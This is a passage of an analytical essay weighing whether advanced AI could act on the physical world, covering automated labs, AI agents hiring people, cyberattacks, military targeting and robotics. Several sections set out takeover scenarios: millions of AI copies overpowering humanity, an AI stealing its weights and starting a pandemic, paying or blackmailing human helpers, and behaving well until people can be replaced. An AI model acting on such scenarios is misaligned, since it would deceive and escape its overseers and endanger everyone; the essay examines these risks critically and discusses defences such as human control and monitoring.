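Amodei's main example is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, which scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it this way. *Think Twice* gives similar cases, such as the hot-air balloon, which the Romans had the means to build but which nobody is known to have flown until 1783. Such discoveries look easier in hindsight than they were. For much of those 25 years nobody knew what CRISPR did in bacteria, and it took experiments, published in 2007, to show that it protected them from viruses. Some of the delay that Amodei blames on a lack of insight was therefore time spent on experiments.

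Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is also a hundredfold speed-up. Several experiments that each depend on the last can fit into ten years, but very few can fit into one. Running projects in parallel increases the number of discoveries without shortening the wait for any particular one.

He makes a similar argument about clinical trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Drugs with larger effects do need smaller trials. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect size, so a drug with four times the effect needs about a sixteenth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. But researchers also have to check for harm, and they can't observe a side effect that takes five years to appear any sooner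 than that, however well the drug works.

This applies to AI that respects the law and patients' safety. Much of the time it takes to develop a cure is spent protecting people, and an AI that didn't care about them could skip those steps. That time is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a reckless project could move.

### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI argues that the bottleneck in much of life science is iteration, the cycle of trying something and learning from the result. Working with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, it had tested this by letting its model GPT-5 direct a laboratory full of robots. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the experiment in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

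Researchers wanted to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply without using living cells. To do this, they mix the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA and other chemicals, and the mixture produces the protein. There are far too many possible mixtures to try them all. GPT-5 chose mixtures to test on plates with 384 tiny wells, and a program checked that the robots could carry out each design. The robots filled the wells, left most plates to react for about 20 hours and measured how much protein each well contained. GPT-5 then received the results and designed the next round.

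In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27 per cent more of it per litre. Only two plates had serious design errors. On one, GPT-5 had converted the units wrongly, and every well contained only two kinds of sugar.

The timing bears directly on Kelly's argument. If all the plates in a round reacted side by side, six rounds of 20 hours would add up to five days, less than 3 per cent of the six months. Most of the remaining time must have gone on things like preparing supplies, waiting for machines and fixing problems, and the last three rounds together took only two months. So organisation took most of the time in this experiment, and better planning or more equipment can reduce that. They would save much less time in an experiment that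 has to follow a mouse through its life.

It is harder to tell how much GPT-5's intelligence contributed. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, credits running experiments around the clock and comparing many hypotheses at once, rather than being smarter than scientists. Ginkgo's staff also wrote the robots' instructions and reformulated chemicals that the robots dispensed badly. After the third round, they switched to a different piece of DNA, improved the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and a paper describing the previous record. Cost and yield improved sharply in the next round, but because all these changes came at once, nobody can say how much of the gain came from GPT-5's ideas. One way to find out would be to give an ordinary search program the same number of plates.

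The result also didn't carry over fully to other proteins. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve others, a standard test detected six of them and a second test detected nine. The task suited an automated laboratory unusually well, because each experiment was quick and cheap and GPT-5 had a single number to improve. Many questions in medicine have none of these advantages.

### A discovery in existing data

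Data from old experiments can also contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown group of enzymes with "only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). About 950 Claude agents searched a huge DNA database (Bassi, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, 2026). The search took 21 hours (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). The agents needed no new samples, because other scientists had already collected and sequenced the DNA.

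This counts against the strongest form of Kelly's claim, since searching existing data did reveal something new about biology. But by early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. CRISPR, too, began as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA, and became useful only after years of laboratory work. Anthropic's finding is promising, but it will take experiments to find out whether it is useful.

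There is also a dispute about who found the system first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told Martínez Ron (2026), in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, that he had described it in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), he had worked on the system for four years and suspected that Claude had drawn on his work. He told Hunt that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied, in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it did not train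 Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

If Mestre is right about the guidance, the 21 hours leave out some of the human thinking that went into the result, and the case is weaker evidence that AI can make such discoveries by itself. It would still be evidence that existing data contain undiscovered biology, whoever found it.

### Whether AI advice becomes laboratory skill

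Few laboratories have robots like Ginkgo's. In the others, people have to carry out an AI's ideas by hand, and advice may not be enough to make them skilful. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks the participants worked on biology tasks with no technical help from staff. Half of them, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

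Access to AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). But the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe in words.

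So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI doing slight harm to AI more than doubling the success rate.

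The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of December 2026. Some failures happened because the models often gave wrong technical details, which newer models probably do less often. Others happened because beginners didn't know what to ask or couldn't recognise a bad answer. A better model might help with that too, especially if it could watch through a camera as they worked, but only a new trial could show how much. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, or the effect of AI connected to automated laboratory equipment.

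That second warning seems justified. GPT-5, the model that directed Ginkgo's robots, became available to the AI group for the last two weeks of the trial. GPT-5 helped to set a record when robots and specialists carried out its designs, but beginners with access to it and several other models did no better on the core tasks than beginners without AI. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the results suggest that what an AI of that generation could achieve in a laboratory depended heavily on who or what did the physical work.

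## Acting through people, money and networks

An AI with no laboratory or factory could still get physical work done by giving people instructions or using machines over a network. Some critics doubt that it could accomplish much this way. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the fullest case for this view in a 2023 Understanding AI article, *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*.

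### Szilard and the bomb

Lee accepts much of what people who worry about AI believe. He sees no reason to doubt that computers will eventually match people at mental work and perhaps surpass them, and he finds it plausible that AI will speed up its own development. He disagrees about what happens next, arguing that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them.

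His main example is Szilard. When Szilard realised in 1939 that fission could produce a bomb, he could not build one himself and had to appeal to President Roosevelt, in the letter that Einstein signed. The Manhattan Project then employed tens of thousands of people and spent billions of dollars, and in 1945 President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use the bombs. An AI that thought of a new weapon would also need people to build it, and would have trouble keeping control of it.

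Szilard's later experience supports Lee's point. In July 1945 he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, and it changed nothing. Yet he had no army and little money, and a government had still built what he imagined within six years, because the government wanted it too. An AI in the same position might get a great deal built as long as powerful people shared its aim, but it would have much more trouble once they disagreed.

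Lee doesn't think superhuman persuasion would solve this problem. People trust old friends more than strangers and are usually easier to persuade in person than by email. An AI has no friends or family and can't meet anyone. It might trick some people into sending money or revealing secrets, but Lee thinks it would need co-conspirators willing to help for months or years and hide it from the people closest to them. He finds it hard to imagine an AI inspiring such loyalty in many people.

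He also argues that human intelligence gave people power mainly by making large, specialised societies possible. A modern weapons expert sent back 100,000 years would probably starve or be killed by Neanderthals before making a gun. Making one takes miners, metalworkers and toolmakers, who all depend on other people's tools.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Maciej Cegłowski similarly argued in a 2016 talk, published on his website Idle Words, that an AI on a server would have to talk people into doing what it wanted, and that it might understand them no better than we understand cats. Stephen Hawking could have given up physics to study cats, and his cat could still have refused to get into its carrier. Einstein was strong enough to force a cat in, but his intelligence wouldn't have helped him. Even groups can lose to less intelligent opponents. In the 1930s Australian soldiers with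 machine guns set out to kill large numbers of emus, but the birds scattered and got away.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) replies that people are much easier to influence than cats. They respond to arguments, payment and threats, even by text or telephone. An AI with an internet connection could trade shares, rent computers and hire staff. If it needed a cat in a carrier, it could pay someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. As for the emus, MIRI says that repeated conflict favours the side that learns faster, and that people went from fighting rats with clubs to using traps, poison and birth control. The reply works well against the cat example, but the rat example is less convincing, since rats are still common after thousands of years of conflict with a far more intelligent species.

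Katja Grace, who led the 2023 AI Impacts survey, makes a more careful argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has more power because other people have passed on their discoveries and built banks, markets and the internet. A machine with human-level intelligence but without such a society should therefore do about as well as Alice. With access to society, a machine twice as clever as any human would get a bigger share of existing technology, but the technology wouldn't be twice as good. The Manhattan Project still took years with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the twentieth century, working on it.

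Grace also looks at how much intelligence helps people today. Someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than their constituents, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, has little influence. One could reply that all humans are about equally intelligent, so we can learn little from these comparisons. Grace offers chess as a counterexample. The gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 rating points, while the gap between random moves and amateur play is between 400 and 2,800 points, by the rough guesses she cites.

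These comparisons are good evidence that money, allies and trust matter a great deal among people. They are weaker evidence about AI, because even the cleverest person can't work in a million places at once, as an AI could. Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, which could leave them in a stronger position than a comparison of individual minds suggests. Her more lasting objection is that if AI systems can't own property, receive wages or hold office, their work will mostly enrich the people who own them. She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

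### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines a system that can do roughly what a person working remotely can, and no more. In his view, the danger comes from how many copies could run at once.

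Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing such a system would need. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives the total running time that the same computing could provide:

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\ \text{per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

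The computing power used to train the system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the US armed forces and their reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each computer.

The estimate depends on the ratio between the computing needed to train the system and the computing needed to run a copy. Karnofsky assumes that the system arrives around 2036. He also assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate, and that training takes ten times the computing the report expected to be available by then. Using the report's figures for both would reduce the number of copies a hundredfold, to about 3 million. But Karnofsky says that the report's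 full set of central assumptions would give more copies than his own, because under them the system arrives later and takes more computing to train.

The figure of 300 million is rough for other reasons too. It accounts only for arithmetic, while Dettmers argues that moving data is what limits chips, and memory was in short supply in 2026. Models that reason at length also use far more computing on a hard problem than on an easy one. 80,000 Hours estimated a number in the millions, based on existing data centres. Three million skilled workers would still be more than ten times Google's staff, so Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on the full 300 million.

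Karnofsky asks readers to imagine that another planet, with a skilled population comparable to ours, is trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry. This is a good answer to Grace's comparison between one mind and a whole society, because millions of copies of an AI could specialise as people do. But the copies would run on computers that humans own and can switch off, whereas the people on the other planet would have their own power stations. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder. He expects a large population of copies to find a way around it, probably with human allies, though he calls his account of how this might happen speculative.

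He also assumes that the copies would work together against their owners. Grace leaves open how much of their effort would go to their own goals rather than to the work people gave them. Jakub Kraus (2025) points out that billions of other capable AI agents may exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some could help people resist it (*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Karnofsky replies that rival systems would offer no protection if they sided with one another. The number of copies can't settle which of them is right, because that depends on the systems' aims.

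### Whether people would help

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the claim that software can't find helpers. Their answer to *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* is that an AI could pay people, trick them, blackmail them or simply ask. Crime bosses have run their organisations from prison. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back, although the model hadn't been trying to win supporters. They also say that another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

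Lee asked for an example of many people keeping a dangerous secret for years out of loyalty to a machine, and none of these examples quite fits. Crime bosses usually have a gang and a reputation for violence before they go to prison. Asking a company to bring back a product takes a few minutes and involves no secrets, and people who go to a parade risk only a wasted evening.

But Lee assumes the helpers would have to know what they were helping with. Most workers on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were building a bomb. They did their jobs for ordinary wages, and few people understood the whole plan. An AI might need paid workers far more than loyal followers, although the Manhattan Project also had a government to rent the land, guard the gates and discourage questions.

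The two sides also disagree about how many helpers an AI would need. Lee expects a new superweapon to take many engineers, a lot of money and large facilities. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. The evidence on experiments doesn't rule this out, but it suggests that a small team would face slow tests and many failures. Kraus similarly thinks that inventing new weapons could still be very hard for an AI only moderately more capable than people.

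### AI agents that hire people

In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people for physical jobs. Semafor mentions advertisements for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour and for playing exhibition badminton at $100. One agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 jobs visible on the site on 20 February. Ninety-nine of them had come through channels designed for software. The median pay was $25 per worker. The site labelled 300 of the 303 advertisers as human, including all 99 that had used the software channels, so workers could not reliably tell whether a person or a program was hiring them. They also could not see what the task was for.

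Many people were willing to do the work. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers, and the 303 jobs attracted about 51,000 applications. But very little work seems to have been done. Advertisers had marked only 37 jobs as completed, and the records for 35 of those showed no worker hired. A reporter who looked for work there for two days earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). Semafor's count of more than 11,000 job advertisements may be misleading. Mehta and Deshkumar think a similar total on the site's homepage counted places for workers rather than advertisements, and a single advertisement could offer 500 places.

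Some of the jobs were clearly meant to cause harm, such as fraud and impersonation. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 advertisements with one false alarm, but the site had no such checks. These rules check one advertisement at a time, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that hiring sites also need to detect combinations of tasks that look harmless separately. It adds that researchers need to study other sites, over longer periods, before they can say how common abuse is.

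The evidence from RentAHuman weakens Lee's claim that an AI would struggle to find helpers, at least for short, cheap tasks that need no loyalty. It doesn't show that an AI could combine thousands of such tasks into a large project. Mehta and Deshkumar also can't tell how many of the 99 jobs came from an AI acting by itself, because a person can use the same channels.

In a longer test, the AI safety start-up Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and games. According to Fortune (2026), Luna hired two full-time workers, and the agent in charge of the company's café advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made offers. People helped Luna with the lease and the permits, as SFist (2026) reports, and Luna didn't tell applicants at the start of their interviews that their only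 boss would be an AI. It also failed to schedule anyone for the shop's opening day, but contacted the staff and got one of them to come in at the last minute.

In August Luna dismissed a worker who, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) called the decision an early glimpse of life with an AI boss. Luna had written the attendance policy, then lost track of it until someone told it to look the policy up. Pirate Wires quotes Andon Labs as saying that Luna "needed a nudge from us" before it decided. Willison (2026) retells how Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded.

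So people will take orders from a manager they know to be software, even one that makes silly mistakes. However, Andon Labs employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, and Luna's authority over them comes only from the company. If Luna told the staff to do something dangerous, they could ring its owners.

### Whether an AI could earn its own money

The shop is poor evidence that AI can make money. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) records significant losses, although the entry is an AI-written summary of press reports. One shop is also a very small sample, and Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was well behind the best models by August.

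AI systems already bring in a great deal of money. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annual revenue in the summer of 2026, almost all of it from work that their models do. The companies received that money, as Grace's argument about ownership would predict. An AI that wanted to spend some of it on its own project would need a person to approve the payment, or would have to get around the company's controls. Karnofsky expects AI systems to raise money by trading in financial markets or selling inventions through human allies. This seems possible for a very capable system, but the allies could keep the money.

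In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues recommend guarding against an AI that tries to manipulate people into helping it by teaching people to recognise manipulation and building software to detect it. Companies already do both against phishing, the fake messages that trick people into giving away passwords. The comparison is discouraging, because phishing still works after decades of training courses. But phishing usually gets a password or a single payment, and persuading someone to give years of service is much harder.

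### Attacks on power grids and pipelines

An AI might also reach machines directly. Lee asked Matthew Middelsteadt, an expert on AI and cybersecurity, for the most important recent computer attacks with physical effects, and he named three.

| Attack | Physical effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States or Israel (2010) | Slowed Iran's enrichment of uranium | Iran's programme continued |
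| Ukrainian power grid, by hackers with suspected ties to Russia (2015) | About 200,000 people lost power | Workers bypassed the computers and restored power within hours |
| Colonial Pipeline in the United States, by criminals demanding a ransom (2021) | Fuel shortages in several states | The pipeline reopened after a few days |

Lee finds this list reassuring. He writes that if AI made such attacks 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging, they would still be a nuisance, not a threat to human existence. Three attacks in about 15 years would become 20 a year. An attack 10 times as damaging as the one on Ukraine would cut power to two million people for a few hours, or to 200,000 people for a day or more. "Nuisance" is too mild a word, since long power cuts kill people who depend on medical equipment or heating. But Lee is right that these attacks would come nowhere near killing everyone.

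His calculation implicitly assumes that the attacks are spread out over time. Ukraine recovered quickly because workers could operate the equipment by hand, but many simultaneous attacks would leave fewer workers for each site. The attackers in these cases also had limited aims, so a similar attack could do more damage. Three past cases are therefore a weak basis for ruling out that a cyberattack could destroy civilisation, though neither point shows that one could.

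On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said that AI had made familiar kinds of attack faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that ordinary good security would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

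These warnings support the part of Lee's imagined future in which attacks become much more common. They are weaker evidence that each attack would do far more damage, because a campaign can target a power company without reaching its machinery. The British assessment also suggests that much of the danger comes from organisations that haven't taken known precautions but still could.

### Harm with AI and harm by AI

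Both warnings are about people who use AI as a tool. Such people already have bodies, bank accounts, homes and friends, so most of Lee's objection doesn't apply to the worry that AI will help them do great harm. A criminal with a capable AI doesn't have to win anyone's loyalty to the machine.

Evidence of misuse is less useful for judging the risk that an AI will act against everyone's wishes. In cases of misuse, a person chooses the target, pays for the computing and deals with problems along the way, and an AI acting alone would have to do all of that itself. Some of the evidence still applies, because a program that can find a weakness in a computer system can do so whether or not a person asked it to.

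Mehta and Deshkumar make a similar distinction in their study of RentAHuman. They found direct evidence that people used automation to hire workers for fraud, but only suggestive evidence that agents hired people in ways their owners hadn't expected. The latter included an account called "Cursor Agent" that advertised parts of a larger task. They also describe a mixed case, in which an outsider uses hidden instructions to take over somebody else's agent. This would be hard to classify as either misuse or an AI acting alone, because neither the agent nor its owner would have chosen the harm. They saw no example of it on the site.

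### AI in military targeting

AI has contributed to large physical effects without having to persuade or hire anyone, because armed forces chose to use it. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

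Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

The protection a human decision provides depends on how much time and information the person has. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. One officer approving them all could do little more than glance at each. Fifty officers sharing the work without sleep would have a little over an hour for each target, which might be enough to notice that a building had become a school. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends experiments such as planting an error to see whether the supervisor catches it, and measuring how supervision worsens as supervisors tire or handle more tasks at once. Without such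 tests, knowing that a human made the decision tells us little about who or what determined the outcome.

In these strikes, people used AI to do harm. Commanders wanted to hit targets and used software to choose them faster. The strikes are still evidence against the idea that software can't affect the physical world on a large scale. Armies already had the manpower and weapons that Lee says an AI would lack, and they let AI influence how to use them because it was useful. Lee recognized this danger in 2023, when he considered increasingly automated weapons that malfunction or are hacked one of the most plausible ways for AI to threaten human existence. He also welcomed an American commitment not to put AI in control of nuclear weapons.

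### Dependence on human workers

Even an AI that could kill everyone would have a reason not to. Lee points out that electricity, telephone networks and the internet depend on many people who constantly repair them. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any superintelligence that relied on it. Few robots, if any, could fix an overhead power line or replace a failed server, and people have to repair the robots too.

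Richards and colleagues extend the argument to the whole supply chain. AI needs mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and internet cables, and people build and run all of them. Until every part is automated, a superintelligence would presumably understand that it needed people, much as people need the plants that produce oxygen. They therefore think cooperation is much more likely than conflict, and they expect full automation to take a long time.

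This is a strong argument against a sudden attack that kills everyone while machines still need human labour, because an AI that planned ahead and needed to keep running would be destroying the workers it depended on. But the argument applies only to that kind of AI, so it doesn't rule out a disastrous mistake or a person ordering an AI to do something suicidal. It also doesn't rule out attacks that kill many people but leave the supply chain working.

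An AI's dependence on human workers also leaves open who would be in charge. The AI could pay or threaten people to keep working until machines could replace them. Farmers depend on their cattle and look after them, but still control them. Karnofsky describes a gradual version of this, in which AI systems behave well for years while companies give them more and more work, including the control of robots and weapons. People would be safe while they were needed, but by the end of that period they would have much less power to object.

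Lee argued in 2023 that this would take decades, giving people plenty of time to change course. His estimate depends on how soon robots can do maintenance work and how fast factories can build them. Time also helps only if people can see that something is wrong. An AI waiting for machines to replace its workers might look just like one doing its job well, so people would need evidence about its aims as well as its behaviour.

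### Keeping people in control of physical systems

Lee proposes keeping people firmly in control of the physical world, an approach he calls "physicalism". Computers that run power plants and pipelines should be on separate networks, with human workers on site. Military drones should have human operators. Self-driving cars might need a manual override so a passenger could take the wheel. He thinks this would be easier than preventing every harmful AI from existing, since criminals and hostile governments will build some of them on purpose.

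The proposal doesn't depend on any theory of what a superintelligence would want, and it would be worth adopting even if no AI ever acted against its owners, because human hackers attack the same systems. Kraus suggests similar measures in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's story, in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus thinks people could make each step harder through better security at AI companies and laboratories, or by using cheap AI models to monitor more powerful ones for signs of trouble.

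But separate networks are not a complete defence. Stuxnet damaged machines at an Iranian plant whose control systems had no direct connection to the internet. A human operator who relies on AI for information and advice may also approve whatever it recommends, so human control can weaken even while the formal rules still require it.

These precautions also take money and time. A company that can monitor fifty sites from one office will not want to pay for staff at all fifty, and an army that takes an hour to check each target may lose to one that takes a minute. Lee accepts that the restrictions may have to go quite far. He suggests limiting the number of self-driving cars on the road if nobody can make them secure against hackers. A government that did this before any serious attack would be restricting a useful technology, possibly one that saves lives, to prevent something its voters had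 never seen happen.

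## Whether AI can control robots

Timothy Lee expects machines to need human workers for decades. This is partly a forecast about robots, because an AI that could use them to repair power lines and replace failed servers would need far fewer people. For most of the history of AI, such robots seemed a long way off, because machines have been worse at handling objects than at reasoning.

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so good that we don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because we aren't very good at it.

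The paradox was still visible in 2026. In the same autumn that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a leading maker of humanoid robots reported that its machines had completed 56 per cent of their attempts to tidy rooms, fold towels and make beds. The paradox describes what has been hard so far, but doesn't imply that it must stay hard. If Moravec was right about the cause, machines need a substitute for that evolutionary practice, and much of the dispute is about where it could come from.

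### From camera images to movement

Traditional industrial robots repeat movements that engineers have programmed. Many newer ones run a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a typical design with two parts. A vision-language model, already trained on pictures and text, interprets the scene and an instruction such as "put the shoes away". A smaller network then combines this interpretation with readings of the robot's posture and produces a short sequence of movements for the arm and gripper. Ordinary control software converts these movements into motor commands, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

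The smaller network starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps. If *a* is the draft sequence of movements, each step computes

$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{old}} + 0.2\,v$$

where *v* is the network's estimate of the direction from random noise towards a sensible movement. To train it, researchers add noise to recorded movements and teach the network to find the way back. This method helps when a task has several good solutions. A person can reach around a vase on the left or on the right, but a robot that averaged the two would hit the vase.

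The best training data come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely through a task, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the video and the position of every motor. This is slow and expensive. Xiaomi collected most of its data, more than 100,000 hours, more cheaply by having people do tasks without a robot, using handheld grippers fitted with cameras. It then used about 10,000 more hours, mostly from real robots, to teach the model to use a robot's body and follow instructions. Ordinary video of people at work is cheaper still, but it contains no motor commands. Simulation lets many virtual robots practise at once. The humanoid maker Figure used more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments to train the balance controller described in its *Introducing Helix 02*.

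### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades.

Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture the right signal. Speech recognition, for example, relies on methods that telephone engineers developed to keep the parts of a sound that a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and a video of someone's hands records nothing that these receptors detect. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took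 a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled the matches and took four times as long.

This shows how much touch helps, but she still lit the match. A robot working at a quarter of human speed for 24 hours would do as much as a person does in six hours. When a reader made a similar point, Brooks replied that he wasn't arguing about speed, and that current approaches won't learn the tasks at all. His example of finding an object in a bag without looking is better, because a camera outside the bag can't help.

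Figure was one of Brooks's two main targets because it planned to train robots on video of people. It has since put touch sensors in its robots' fingertips and cameras in their palms, though the training video still contains no touch data. VnExpress' *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* reports that these robots have unscrewed bottle caps, picked out single pills when something blocked their view, and dispensed exact amounts from a syringe. These are company demonstrations of a few chosen tasks. They support Brooks's view that robots need touch, but also suggest that companies can add some of it fairly quickly.

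The best experimental support for Brooks's point about sensors comes from Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*. They trained simulated robot arms to put a peg in a hole and varied the clearance *P* between the two. The number of demonstrations *N* that the robot needed for a given success rate followed

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P-c} + n$$

where *m* and *n* are constants and *c* is a limit on the system's precision. As the clearance approaches *c*, the amount of data needed grows without bound. In their basic set-up *c* was 2.35 millimetres. By their fitted values, a robot needs about 430 demonstrations to succeed half the time with 10 millimetres of clearance, 1,900 with 5 and 7,300 with 4. At 3 millimetres, which is beyond the range they tested, the formula gives nearly two million.

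More data can't get a robot past this limit, but better equipment and teaching can lower it. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised *c* to 3.85 millimetres, and clearer demonstrations lowered it to 1.27. Xu and colleagues didn't test touch sensors or real robots, so the exact figures may not apply in a factory.

Brooks also warns that full-sized walking robots are dangerous when they fall, and advises people to stay at least three metres away. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it lands with about sixteen times the energy. This danger limits the use of such robots near people, but it matters less in a factory without people.

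Brooks's forecast is also less discouraging than his title. He expects plenty of robots in fifteen years, many of them with wheels and two-fingered grippers, though companies will still call them humanoids. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this view as well as long experience. If he is right, investors in human-shaped robots will lose a lot of money. An AI trying to run a warehouse or a mine would be much less affected, because it could use robots of whatever shape worked.

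### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, agrees that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but questions how soon. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. A rough calculation for the text alone gives a similar figure. If the training text is 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read) and a person reads 250 words, or about 330 tokens, a minute, reading it all without sleep would take about 86,000 years.

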